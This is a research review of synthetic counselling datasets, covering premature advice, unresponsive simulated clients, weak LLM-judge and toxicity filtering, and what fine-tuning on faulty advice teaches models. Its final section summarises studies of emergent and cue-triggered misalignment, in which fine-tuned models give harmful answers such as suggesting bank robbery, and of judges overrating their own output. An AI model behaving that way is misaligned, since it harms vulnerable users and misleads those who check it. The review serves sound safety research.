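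With this design, the solution agent prepares advice at every turn, including the first, and the advice reaches the client unless the technique agent leaves it out. A developer could count how often the technique agent chose a solution and how early, which could be an advantage over a script by a single model, where the decision to give advice isn't recorded separately. When Mandal and colleagues removed the technique agent, GPT-4o's average score for the sessions fell from 3.43 to 3.09 out of 6 for collaboration and from 4.08 to 3.85 for guided discovery. So the choice of technique seems to matter, though these scores don't isolate the effect of when advice is given.

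Seven licensed clinical psychologists compared 50 MAGneT sessions with 50 sessions that a single agent wrote for the same clients using the Psych8k prompt. Two of them judged each pair on nine aspects without knowing which method produced which session. Averaged over the nine aspects, they preferred MAGneT in 77.2% of comparisons. For clients with a negative attitude, they preferred it in 31 of 34 comparisons on exploration and 28 of 34 on directiveness. Directiveness counted as a merit in the study, so the result can't show that the MAGneT sessions contained less premature advice.

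The result is also relative. Both methods used the same small Llama 3 model for the counsellor, and GPT-4o gave the MAGneT sessions only 2.93 out of 6 for their strategy for change. When the researchers gave all the tasks to one much larger Llama model, it did better than the team of agents. Dividing the tasks among agents may mostly compensate for a small model's weakness.

Mandal and colleagues then fine-tuned small Llama 3 models on about 450 sessions from each method and again used GPT-4o as the judge. The MAGneT-trained model scored 4.03 for guided discovery, compared with 3.65 for the Psych8k method and 3.37 for the CACTUS method. They report an average improvement of 6.9% on the CTRS items, which is a percentage of the full 0-to-6 scale, or about 0.4 points. The comparison with CACTUS is weak evidence about the published CACTUS dataset, because they regenerated the sessions with the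 small Llama model instead of GPT-4o.

### Comparison with human support

Most of these tests compare one synthetic dataset with another, but *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten datasets using human conversations as the reference. The human set, ESConv, contains 1,300 text chats in which crowd workers with some training in emotional support helped people with a personal problem. Two other sets are partly human. One consists of performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, and the other, PsyDial, keeps real counsellors' turns but uses a model to rewrite the client's.

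The other seven datasets are synthetic and include CACTUS and SimPsyDial, but not SmileChat or MAGneT. PsychEval (2026) contains sessions that GPT-5 wrote from published clinical case reports, and a chain of cooperating agents generated PsyChain (2026). Gong and colleagues generated the last three sets, 2,050 dialogues in all, to compare single-pass writing with conversations between two models under similar instructions.

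The model GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion in every client turn, and the researchers converted these labels into distress scores between 0 and 1. Each counsellor turn received one of eight strategy labels. The table gives the share of counsellor turns for the three most relevant strategies, and the share of conversations in which the client's last turns were positive.

| Dataset | Questions | Affirmation and reassurance | Suggestions | Positive endings |
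|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human peer support) | 23.8% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 67.3% |
| CACTUS | 26.2% | 25.2% | 32.5% | 78.2% |
| SimPsyDial | 17.6% | 17.1% | 49.0% | 84.2% |
| PsychEval | 47.4% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| PsyChain | 7.4% | 23.8% | 47.4% | 88.2% |
| Gong and colleagues, single pass | 14.1% | 50.1% | 17.9% | 60.8% |
| Gong and colleagues, two models | 4.7% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% |

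Suggestions are more than twice as common in CACTUS as in human peer support, and more than three times as common in SimPsyDial, even though Qiu and Lan told their counsellor to concentrate on exploring. Gong and colleagues also told the counsellor in their two-model dialogues to avoid early advice and ask follow-up questions, but 38.2% of its turns were suggestions and 4.7% were questions. PsyChain also has a high share of suggestions, so dividing the work among agents doesn't prevent this.

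Single-pass writing is an exception, with a share of suggestions (about 18%) close to that of human counsellors, but half of its counsellor turns are affirmation. The prompt asked for a gentle counsellor who validates feelings, and the model seems to have focused on that. A model trained on these dialogues would be more likely to over-validate than to give advice too early. PsychEval's instructions called for frequent questions and for homework at the end of every session, and questions and suggestions together make up 94% of its counsellor turns. Synthetic counsellors therefore differ in their biases. Each uses a narrow range of behaviours, and the prompt strongly influences which ones.

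CBT sessions normally end with something for the client to try, and a good suggestion after half an hour of exploration is good counselling. Gong and colleagues report how many suggestions there were, but not when they came or whether they suited the client. A high share of suggestions is therefore a reason to look for premature advice, but does not show how much of the advice was premature.

Each turn gets only one label, even if it reassures the client and then asks a question, so the labels may hide some of the questions in synthetic dialogues. The researchers compared the emotion labels with those of two other models on 705 client turns and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect). They don't report a similar check for the strategy labels, or a comparison of either set of labels with human ratings. Still, labelling errors would have to be large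 and very one-sided to explain the difference between 14.5% and 49.0%.

Peer support is also an imperfect standard for professional counselling. The human supporters talked about themselves in 11.9% of their turns, which counsellors generally avoid. But this probably doesn't explain the excess of suggestions, because professionals seem to make fewer than peers. Suggestions made up 8.6% of the real counsellors' turns in PsyDial and 5.8% in the performed demonstrations. The second figure is a little misleading because motivational interviewing discourages unrequested advice and many turns in those transcripts fit none of the main strategies.

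### Clients who improve too easily, or not at all

The frequency of positive endings varies even more than that of suggestions. In CACTUS, SimPsyDial and PsyChain, positive endings are more common than in human support, which fits the complaint that simulated clients are too compliant. In the two-model dialogues by Gong and colleagues, only 19.5% of clients ended positively. The researchers had instructed these simulated clients to be reluctant and to doubt suggestions. The client's mood never changed between positive, neutral and negative in 43.7% of these conversations, compared with 0.8% of the human chats.

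Developers can therefore make simulated clients less agreeable, but the clients may then exaggerate this behaviour. PsychEval instructed its clients to resist at least once per session and to go off topic once or twice. Their mood changed from one turn to the next about 51% of the time, compared with 39% for real people. Some of the clients that talked to a separate counsellor model also stopped playing their role after several turns and began to sound like the counsellor.

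The human conversations also varied more than those in any other dataset. The client recovered early in about 30% of them, recovered late in 27%, and remained highly distressed throughout in 12%. In an early version of the two-model set, the client remained highly distressed throughout in 93% of conversations. Generating more dialogues with the same set-up would repeat this pattern.

An earlier study, *Feel the Difference?* (2025), compared emotional arcs in real and synthetic CBT sessions. According to Gong and colleagues, it suggests that dialogues can be fluent and clinically well structured but still have unrealistic emotional dynamics. This comparison with real therapy makes it less likely that the differences from ESConv only reflect the difference between peer support and counselling.

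### Why responsiveness matters for advice

Whether advice is premature depends on the client, and the client's next message is often the first sign that it was. A client might reply that she has already tried that, or change the subject. A good counsellor notices and goes back to asking questions. A fine-tuned model can learn to do this only from dialogues in which clients react to premature advice and counsellors adjust.

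Gong and colleagues measured part of this with conditional mutual information, written *I*(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ). Here *Y*ₜ is the client's current level of distress (low, medium or high), *X*ₜ is the strategy the counsellor uses next, and *Y*ₜ₊₁ is the client's level of distress in the following turn. It measures how much knowing the counsellor's strategy improves a prediction of the client's next level of distress when the current level is already known. A value of 0 bits means that knowing the strategy doesn't improve the prediction.

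Chance and timing can both inflate the result. Chance patterns always produce a value above zero, so the researchers shuffled the counsellor turns among moments when clients were equally distressed and subtracted the average result. Timing matters because if the counsellor always gives advice near the end and the client always cheers up near the end, the advice will seem to work even if the client ignores it. To remove this effect, they shuffled turns only within the same fifth of the conversation.

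After both corrections, the value was 0.039 bits for human peer support, 0.016 for SimPsyDial, 0.014 for the single-pass dialogues and about 0.004 for both PsyChain and the two-model dialogues. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the counsellor's emotion instead of the strategy, all the synthetic sets were clearly below the human value of 0.019 bits.

These numbers are small even for human conversations, since a single turn rarely decides how someone feels next, and they measure prediction, not cause. CACTUS is an exception on strategy, where it scored 0.040 bits, as high as the human conversations, with PsychEval close behind. Gong and colleagues attribute this to joint authorship, since in both datasets one model wrote both speakers from a plan and could make the client's relief follow the counsellor's technique. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a high score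 doesn't prove that a counsellor is responsive. The low scores are easier to interpret. In SimPsyDial and the two-model dialogues, the client's distress hardly depends on what the counsellor has just done, so these dialogues contain little information about which advice helps.

### Why better prompts did not repair it

Gong and colleagues tested whether extra instructions in the prompt could correct several faults in synthetic conversations. For each fault, they had GPT-4o write 100 single-pass conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the extra instructions. Some of the instructions worked. Asking for gradual improvement moved the client's first clear sign of relief from 26% to 38% of the way through the conversation, closer to the human figure of 56%. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, though with 100 conversations per prompt this difference could be chance.

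The instructions about individual turns had much less effect. One was for the counsellor to choose whichever response suited the moment, from a list that included questions, reflection and information, rather than validate every time. The share of turns using the two most common strategies fell only from 79.8% to 78.5%. Another was for the client to react to the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message. The emotion measure rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, and the strategy measure rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, a third of the human value.

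The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models used a somewhat more even mix of strategies than GPT-4o to begin with, but none closed as much as 15% of the gap to human conversations on either measure of responsiveness. This is consistent with Shaikh and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5, when prompted, timed its follow-up questions poorly.

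Gong and colleagues conclude that a prompt can specify the overall shape of a conversation more easily than how each turn depends on the last. A model can follow an instruction such as "improve slowly" largely independently of any particular reply. An instruction to choose the right response for the moment requires judgement that the generator lacked. The simulated client also had little to react to. If nearly every counsellor turn is warm and validating, few cold or badly timed replies occur that could make a client feel worse.

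The experiment only partly tested what prompts can do. The extra instructions conflicted with the original ones, which still required the counsellor to be gentle and set fixed message numbers for the opening, exploration and closing. A prompt without those fixed numbers might have worked better. The researchers also tested the instructions only in single-pass generation, where the same model writes both the advice and the client's reaction to it.

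## Why data checks miss inappropriate advice

Instructions to the generator don't reliably prevent bad advice, so a lot depends on how developers check the dialogues afterwards. They can use a toxicity detector, have an LLM judge score the dialogues, or ask people to read a sample. These checks can remove broken or offensive dialogues, but most don't measure whether the advice suits the client, and some give a counsellor a higher score for offering more advice.

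### Toxicity scores

In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J, a fairly small model, to write 65,000 emotional support dialogues. They fine-tuned it on 100 conversations from ESConv, a human peer-support dataset, and had it continue from short posts about personal problems. They then scored every message with Perspective API, which detects toxic comments in online discussions. The average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0597, compared with 0.0613 for ESConv.

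Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, ran the same test on ExTES, a set of 11,177 dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, starting from 87 examples. ExTES scored 0.0501 and ESConv 0.0760. (The two teams got different scores for ESConv, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.)

Low scores like these are good, but they are very weak evidence that the advice is appropriate. In Qiu and colleagues' study, very few of the unsafe replies were toxic. The averages also include the clients' messages, so a dataset can score better just because its clients are less angry.

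The AugESC researchers chose a sample dialogue in which a person has moved to a new state and has no friends there. The supporter asks two questions, then remarks, "If only you were that lucky with people in general", and in the next message recommends online social groups. The remark is tactless and the advice comes early, but neither contains an insult, a threat or a swear word.

Zheng and colleagues decided not to remove AugESC dialogues for toxicity. They worried that toxicity detectors are biased, and that a supporter can't relieve someone's distress without discussing the problem in depth. One of their comparisons supports the second worry. Human readers rated dialogues from BlenderBot, a chatbot with built-in safety mechanisms, the safest but least helpful. The researchers think BlenderBot got these ratings because it usually avoids sensitive topics. A filter that scores avoidance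 highly could therefore favour dialogues in which the counsellor changes the subject when a client mentions suicide.

### The CACTUS filter

Lee and colleagues checked the CACTUS dialogues for counselling skill, which is much closer to the problem of inappropriate advice. They first removed dialogues with the wrong format or length, which left 35,252. GPT-3.5 then scored each of these from 0 to 6 on six CTRS items, and the researchers discarded any dialogue with an average below 5. This left 31,577 dialogues, which were 89.6% of those scored and 86.3% of the original set.

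The six items were understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, and strategy for change. A counsellor who lectures should score low on guided discovery, but averaging the six scores weakens the penalty. A dialogue that scores 0 for guided discovery and 6 for the other five items averages 5, which is enough to pass.

The researchers left out the other five items. They considered feedback, pacing and homework unsuitable for text-based counselling, and thought the intake form made an agenda unnecessary. They dropped the item on applying CBT techniques because they believed GPT couldn't do this, which is an odd reason in a CBT dataset. The feedback item would have been useful because it covers whether the therapist checks how the client is responding to the session. Homework was also relevant, since all three printed sessions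 with Margaret end with a task for her to try at work. Even the full scale has no item for safety in a crisis.

GPT-3.5 probably scored the dialogues too high. The usual competence threshold in CBT trials is 40 points over 11 items, or about 3.6 per item, and GPT-3.5 gave nearly nine in ten CACTUS dialogues an average of at least 5. The items differ, so the comparison is rough, but such a high pass rate would be remarkable for human therapists.

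Lee and colleagues compared an LLM judge with expert ratings, using 100 conversations from two trained models. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the expert scores for CBT skills but only 0.19 for general counselling skills. Crowd workers did worse, at 0.08 and 0.17. This gives some support for using GPT-4o to judge CBT technique, but GPT-3.5 filtered the dataset. The researchers also report that filtering improved the trained model's skills, but they measured those skills on the same six items, so the test couldn't detect a fault that the items don't cover.

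### How few dialogues people rate

Human readers could notice what an automatic score leaves out, but they usually rate a tiny part of the dataset.

| Dataset | Dialogues | Rated by people | Raters | Rating for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugESC | 65,000 | 60 | College students | Yes |
| ExTES | 11,177 | 100 | College students | No |
| CACTUS | 31,577 | 100 | Crowd workers | No |

If 1% of the AugESC dialogues contained dangerous advice, that would be 650 dialogues, and a random sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time. The ExTES team reviewed dialogues as ChatGPT produced them, and fewer than 10% needed changes. The typical problems were formatting errors, missing or wrong strategy labels, and missing details.

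The rating questions matter as much as the sample size. AugESC's "unsafety" rating covered toxic language, immoral suggestions and sensitive topics such as medicine. Every dialogue that lost points did so because it touched on a potentially sensitive topic, such as alcohol. A dialogue could therefore lose points because the client mentioned drinking, while bad advice about drinking went unnoticed. The CACTUS crowd workers rated "guidance" by how specific and practical the counsellor's suggestions were, so a detailed plan would score well even in the second message.

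The ExTES dialogues scored slightly higher than their human-based examples for helpfulness (2.61 against 2.48 out of 3) and slightly lower for understanding (2.52 against 2.64). The differences are small, but they are what one would expect from a supporter who gives full answers before learning much about the problem. High ratings from readers also don't show that clients benefit. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), model replies rivalled therapists' in perceived quality, but the researchers warn that nobody knows how such ratings translate to clinical results.

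### CounselBench

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 100 mental health professionals and nine language models judge the same answers to 100 questions. The questions covered 20 topics and came from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous questions. Each question had four answers: the most upvoted answer from a therapist, and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

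Each professional rated 20 answers without knowing that models had written some of them. Five professionals rated each answer, which gave 2,000 evaluations. The professionals scored overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity, and marked whether the answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. They also copied the passages that concerned them and explained their ratings. The table gives the averages from the latest version of the study (March 2026). Factual consistency is out of 4 and the other scores are out of 5. For toxicity, a lower score is better.

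| Answers from | Overall | Empathy | Specificity | Factual consistency | Toxicity | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

The therapists' low scores are weak evidence about therapy, because informal forum posts are very different from therapy sessions. The result for Llama 3.3 is more relevant to filtering. It scored better than the therapists and the other two models on everything except medical advice, where it was the worst of the three models. A developer who kept the answers with the highest overall quality would have favoured the model that gave inappropriate medical advice most often.

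The most serious flags were for medication advice. GPT-4 occasionally recommended specific types of medication, such as SSRI antidepressants. All three models sometimes suggested therapy techniques such as CBT or mindfulness, which the professionals thought needed tailoring and supervision.

How often a professional flagged medical advice seems to depend partly on the professional. On 64 answers that raters of every experience level had judged, professionals with one to three years' experience flagged medical advice 19% of the time, and those with five to ten years flagged it 2%. Li and colleagues didn't calculate how well raters agreed on medical advice. Agreement on the five scores was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and far better than among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, perhaps because Li and colleagues' answers differed more in quality.

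The nine LLM judges rated the same answers as the professionals, using the same criteria. Most gave higher scores, and they often rated the answers as perfect or nearly perfect for factual consistency. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity ratings, even to answers that professionals had marked as potentially harmful. The researchers then asked the judges to pick out problem sentences, and compared these with sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most judges found none of the sentences flagged as toxic or incorrect, though some found a few of those flagged for unauthorised medical advice.

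Li and colleagues also stress that every LLM judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, while the professionals put Gemini last among the models. This is a weaker point, because the professionals' averages for the two differed by only 0.02.

For a harder test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six particular faults, such as naming a medication or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered them, and five other practitioners checked the 1,080 answers. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its answers to the therapy-technique questions and named medication in 47% of its answers to the medication questions. No other model exceeded 10% on medication. The percentages are rough because each fault had only 20 questions, but newer models aren't always more cautious.

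Eight LLM judges then looked for the same faults, given a definition and an example of each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of faults a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Across all models and faults, the practitioners found a given fault in about 26% of answers, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored about 0.42, close to the best model's score. The most accurate of the eight judges was right about 74% of the time, which a judge could match by flagging nothing.

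### Ranking models and finding bad replies

LLM judges look more reliable when comparing models. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, four judges ranked models for guidance in much the same order as human experts did, with ICCs between 0.85 and 0.95. Guidance meant offering structure, next steps and recommendations, so the judges were good at recognising which models gave plenty of advice. They agreed less with the experts on safety, where the ICCs ran from 0.26 to 0.69, and from 0.12 to 0.60 when the scores had to match in level as well as order. All four judges overrated empathy, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

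The safety figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, because the experts gave every model a high average for safety (4.46 to 4.96) and such a narrow range lowers the ICC. With only nine models per judge, the estimates are also very uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge of safety, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.96.

The researchers averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before comparing judges with experts. This is the bigger limitation for filtering data, because a judge could rank the models perfectly and still miss most of the dangerous replies.

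### Models that overrate their own work

A judge may be especially lenient when it scores text that it wrote itself. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this in six models that are now old, on translation, maths and a writing task with required words. They defined a model's bias as

Bias = (1/*n*) Σ (E[*θ̂*ᵢ] − *θ*ᵢ),

where *θ*ᵢ is the true quality of output *i* and E[*θ̂*ᵢ] is the score the model can be expected to give it. A positive value means that the model overrates its own work.

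Each model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, and kept the revision only if the model itself scored it higher. A human rater scored 50 of GPT-4's Yoruba-to-English translations before and after ten revisions. The rater found no measurable improvement, but GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale. The translations did become more fluent according to an automatic measure.

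In one example, the original sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's second revision described non-diabetic rats that "have developed diabetes", and GPT-4 judged it free of errors, but the human rater took off 11 points. Revisions to a counselling reply could be just as superficial, making the wording warmer but keeping the same bad advice.

Picking the highest-scoring outputs made the bias worse. When Llama 2 7B chose the best of 32 translations by its own scores, its bias was 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 when it wrote only one. The outputs that a model scores highest include many that it overrates, so a strict score cut-off doesn't solve the problem. The same problem arises when developers use a judge's scores as a training reward.

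Larger Llama 2 models had less bias, and so did models that received accurate feedback from outside. That feedback came from a system with access to a correct translation, which has no equivalent in counselling. Xu and colleagues left open whether models also favour the output of related models, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 judged the CACTUS dialogues leniently because GPT-4o wrote them.

LLM judges may also overrate text because of its style, whoever wrote it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes an automated grader for a Polish legal exam that overvalued conventional style and length, and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass. A legal exam is very different from counselling, but synthetic counselling dialogues are also usually fluent and conventional.

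### What filtering does to the share of faults

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 of 30,000 dialogues (5%) contain inappropriate advice. One check rejects 60% of the faulty dialogues and 10% of the sound ones. This leaves 600 faulty dialogues and 25,650 sound ones, so about 2.3% of the filtered set is faulty. Another check shares the generator's blind spot and can't tell the two groups apart, so it rejects 10% of each. This leaves 1,350 faulty dialogues among 27,000, which is still 5%, even though the developers could now describe the dataset as quality-filtered.

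In general, if a share *p* of the dialogues is faulty, and the check rejects a share *s* of the faulty ones and *f* of the sound ones, the faulty share afterwards is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

A data check lowers the share of faulty dialogues only if it rejects a larger fraction of the faulty dialogues than of the sound ones. Suppose 5% of the dialogues are faulty. A check that scores confident advice highly might reject 5% of the faulty dialogues and 10% of the sound ones, which would raise the faulty share to about 5.3%.

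The pass rate doesn't show which of these has happened. The first check passes 87.5% of the dialogues and the second passes 90%, so the 89.6% that passed GPT-3.5's scoring in CACTUS could come from a useful filter or a useless one. Developers need to know *s* and *f*, which the papers on AugESC, ExTES and CACTUS don't report.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 of 0.50 and accuracy of 70% on CounselBench imply, roughly, that it caught somewhat more than half of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. If 5% of the answers in a dataset were faulty, a filter with those rates would reduce that share to about 3% and discard more than a quarter of the dataset. The professionals wrote the test questions to provoke faults, so the rates for ordinary dialogues could be quite different.

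### The case for relying on judges

Without LLM judges, there would often be hardly any checking. At five minutes per dialogue, a person would need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 of them. A model can score them all cheaply, using the same criteria each time. Judges are also improving. In CounselBench, GPT-5 was the only judge whose ranking came close to the professionals'. Most of the judges in these studies are now at least a year old, so current models may well do better.

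But consistency helps only if the judge is right. Human raters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or show up as disagreement, while a single judge can make the same mistake in every dialogue with no sign of a problem.

Better evidence for LLM judges comes from clinical tasks. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted known faults, such as acting on the wrong patient, in records of AI agents' work. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of the faults, a checker with fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, an omission similar to a counsellor never asking about suicide.

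These rates may not carry over to counselling, because a wrong patient is much easier to define than a badly timed suggestion, but the method could. Clinicians could plant each kind of inappropriate advice, including omissions such as a missed hint of suicide, in whole dialogues that are otherwise sound. Developers would then test a judge unrelated to the generator and report how many faults of each kind it caught and how many sound dialogues it rejected. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the generator's own dialogues that the judge had passed, because planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. High detection rates in both tests would be a good reason to rely on the judge, at least for faults that most clinicians agree on.

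## What a model learns from faulty advice

Some faulty dialogues will pass any realistic check. A model trained on them will probably copy the faults, and experiments outside counselling suggest that the training could have other effects too. Models trained on wrong advice have given harmful answers to unrelated questions, models trained on warmer wording have made more factual errors, and some models have picked up a preference from data that contained no mention of it. Copying is the best established of these effects. It is probably the most important for counselling, because the others depend on conditions that many synthetic dialogues may not meet.

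### Copying the replies

Fine-tuning makes the replies in a dataset more probable by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a single reply, the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the conversation so far, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the counsellor's reply, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token.

The formula shows how a model can learn bad timing even from a dataset with no harmful sentences. Suppose a client says in her second message that she can't see the point of anything, and the counsellor suggests a daily walk. Because the conversation *x* is still very short, training makes the model more likely to suggest a walk early in similar conversations. It also makes the model less likely to ask directly about suicide, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 and making one reply more likely makes the others less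 likely.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measure of copying. They fine-tuned open models on wrong or unsafe advice about careers, education and cars, using 5,900 examples for each subject. After one pass through the career advice, about 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers about careers were misaligned, roughly meaning harmful. Because every training example was bad, the result doesn't show how often a model would repeat a fault in one dialogue out of twenty.

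Counselling models also seem to reproduce patterns in their training data. The same small Llama model scored far higher for guided discovery after training on CACTUS than on SmileChat, but those datasets differ in much more than the quality of their advice.

### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on subjects the examples never mention, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether bad advice has the same effect.

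The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones were more technical and harder to spot. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

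They then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Some of the questions resemble what someone might bring to counselling, such as one from a user who thinks she is pregnant and says the man has stopped replying to her.

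Training on correct health advice didn't cause misalignment, but training on subtly or obviously wrong health advice did, to about the same degree as wrong advice on other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Across the subjects, subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

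Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why the misbehaviour spread. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

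If this explanation is right, typical counselling faults may not spread in the same way. A malicious character might give dangerous advice about medication, but a kind friend with no training could easily offer a solution too early. The wrong answers in the experiment were also deliberately wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on natural human errors, such as wrong maths solutions and insecure code, they found less than 1% misalignment after excluding models that had become incoherent. None of those datasets consisted of bad advice, so it's unclear whether the lack of intent or the subject matter made the difference.

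Rewarding bad advice can have this effect even if the dataset contains no bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and again found misalignment in several subjects. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. A developer who used a biased LLM judge as a reward could in principle cause something similar, though a judge that overrates confident advice is much less extreme than one designed to reward mistakes.

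### How much wrong advice it takes

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 health answers, varying the share that was subtly wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% wrong data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Five per cent is a plausible share of bad advice for a counselling dataset. A clean score on a safety test therefore doesn't prove that the bad data had no effect, although a more active feature isn't itself a harmful reply.

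Paulo and colleagues found that far fewer bad examples can be enough to misalign a model if there are no good ones among them. They asked the same 44 questions ten times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9, with anything below 3 counting as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of OLMo's original answers as aligned. After OLMo was trained on all the wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced a slightly higher rate than the full set. Those 295 examples were the model's only training data, so this doesn't mean that a mostly sound dataset with 5% bad advice would have the same effect.

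The researchers also examined whether some examples matter more than others. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it causes in the model during training with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then tested these estimates by removing examples and retraining the model.

| Career examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
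| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Filtering looks unlikely to solve the problem, since removing even a well-chosen fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their influence. The rankings also differed between models, so a list of dangerous examples made for one model would be a poor guide for another. For car advice, the correlation between different models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Repeated runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

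In one case, emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Fewer than 200 examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. The researchers didn't test recovery in a model trained on wrong health advice.

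The recovery was also less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. By analogy, a counselling model could stop giving alarming answers to general questions but keep giving clients premature advice.

### Mixing in ordinary data

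To test an interpretability tool, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad advice. This is more realistic than using bad advice alone, which few developers would knowingly do. Two models were trained on bad medical advice, two on risky financial advice and two on encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Only one, a Qwen model trained on the financial advice, showed emergent misalignment. The researchers attribute the other five models' good behaviour to the chat data.

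*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports less encouraging results from training with and without added chat data on the same three subjects. The chat data slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but didn't eliminate it, and the subject of the bad advice mattered much more. This is the more direct test of mixing because it includes models trained on the bad advice alone.

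Mixing harmless examples into harmful training data may only hide the problem, even when it appears to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful recipes for fish and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they did give them when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and did so more often as the share of harmful recipes increased.

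A counselling dataset could have a similar pattern if its worst replies were concentrated in dialogues about, say, suicide or psychosis. The model might then do well on general safety questions and behave badly only with the clients most at risk. But the pattern was unusually easy to learn from the recipes because every fish recipe was harmful, and bad counselling replies are unlikely to match a topic that closely.

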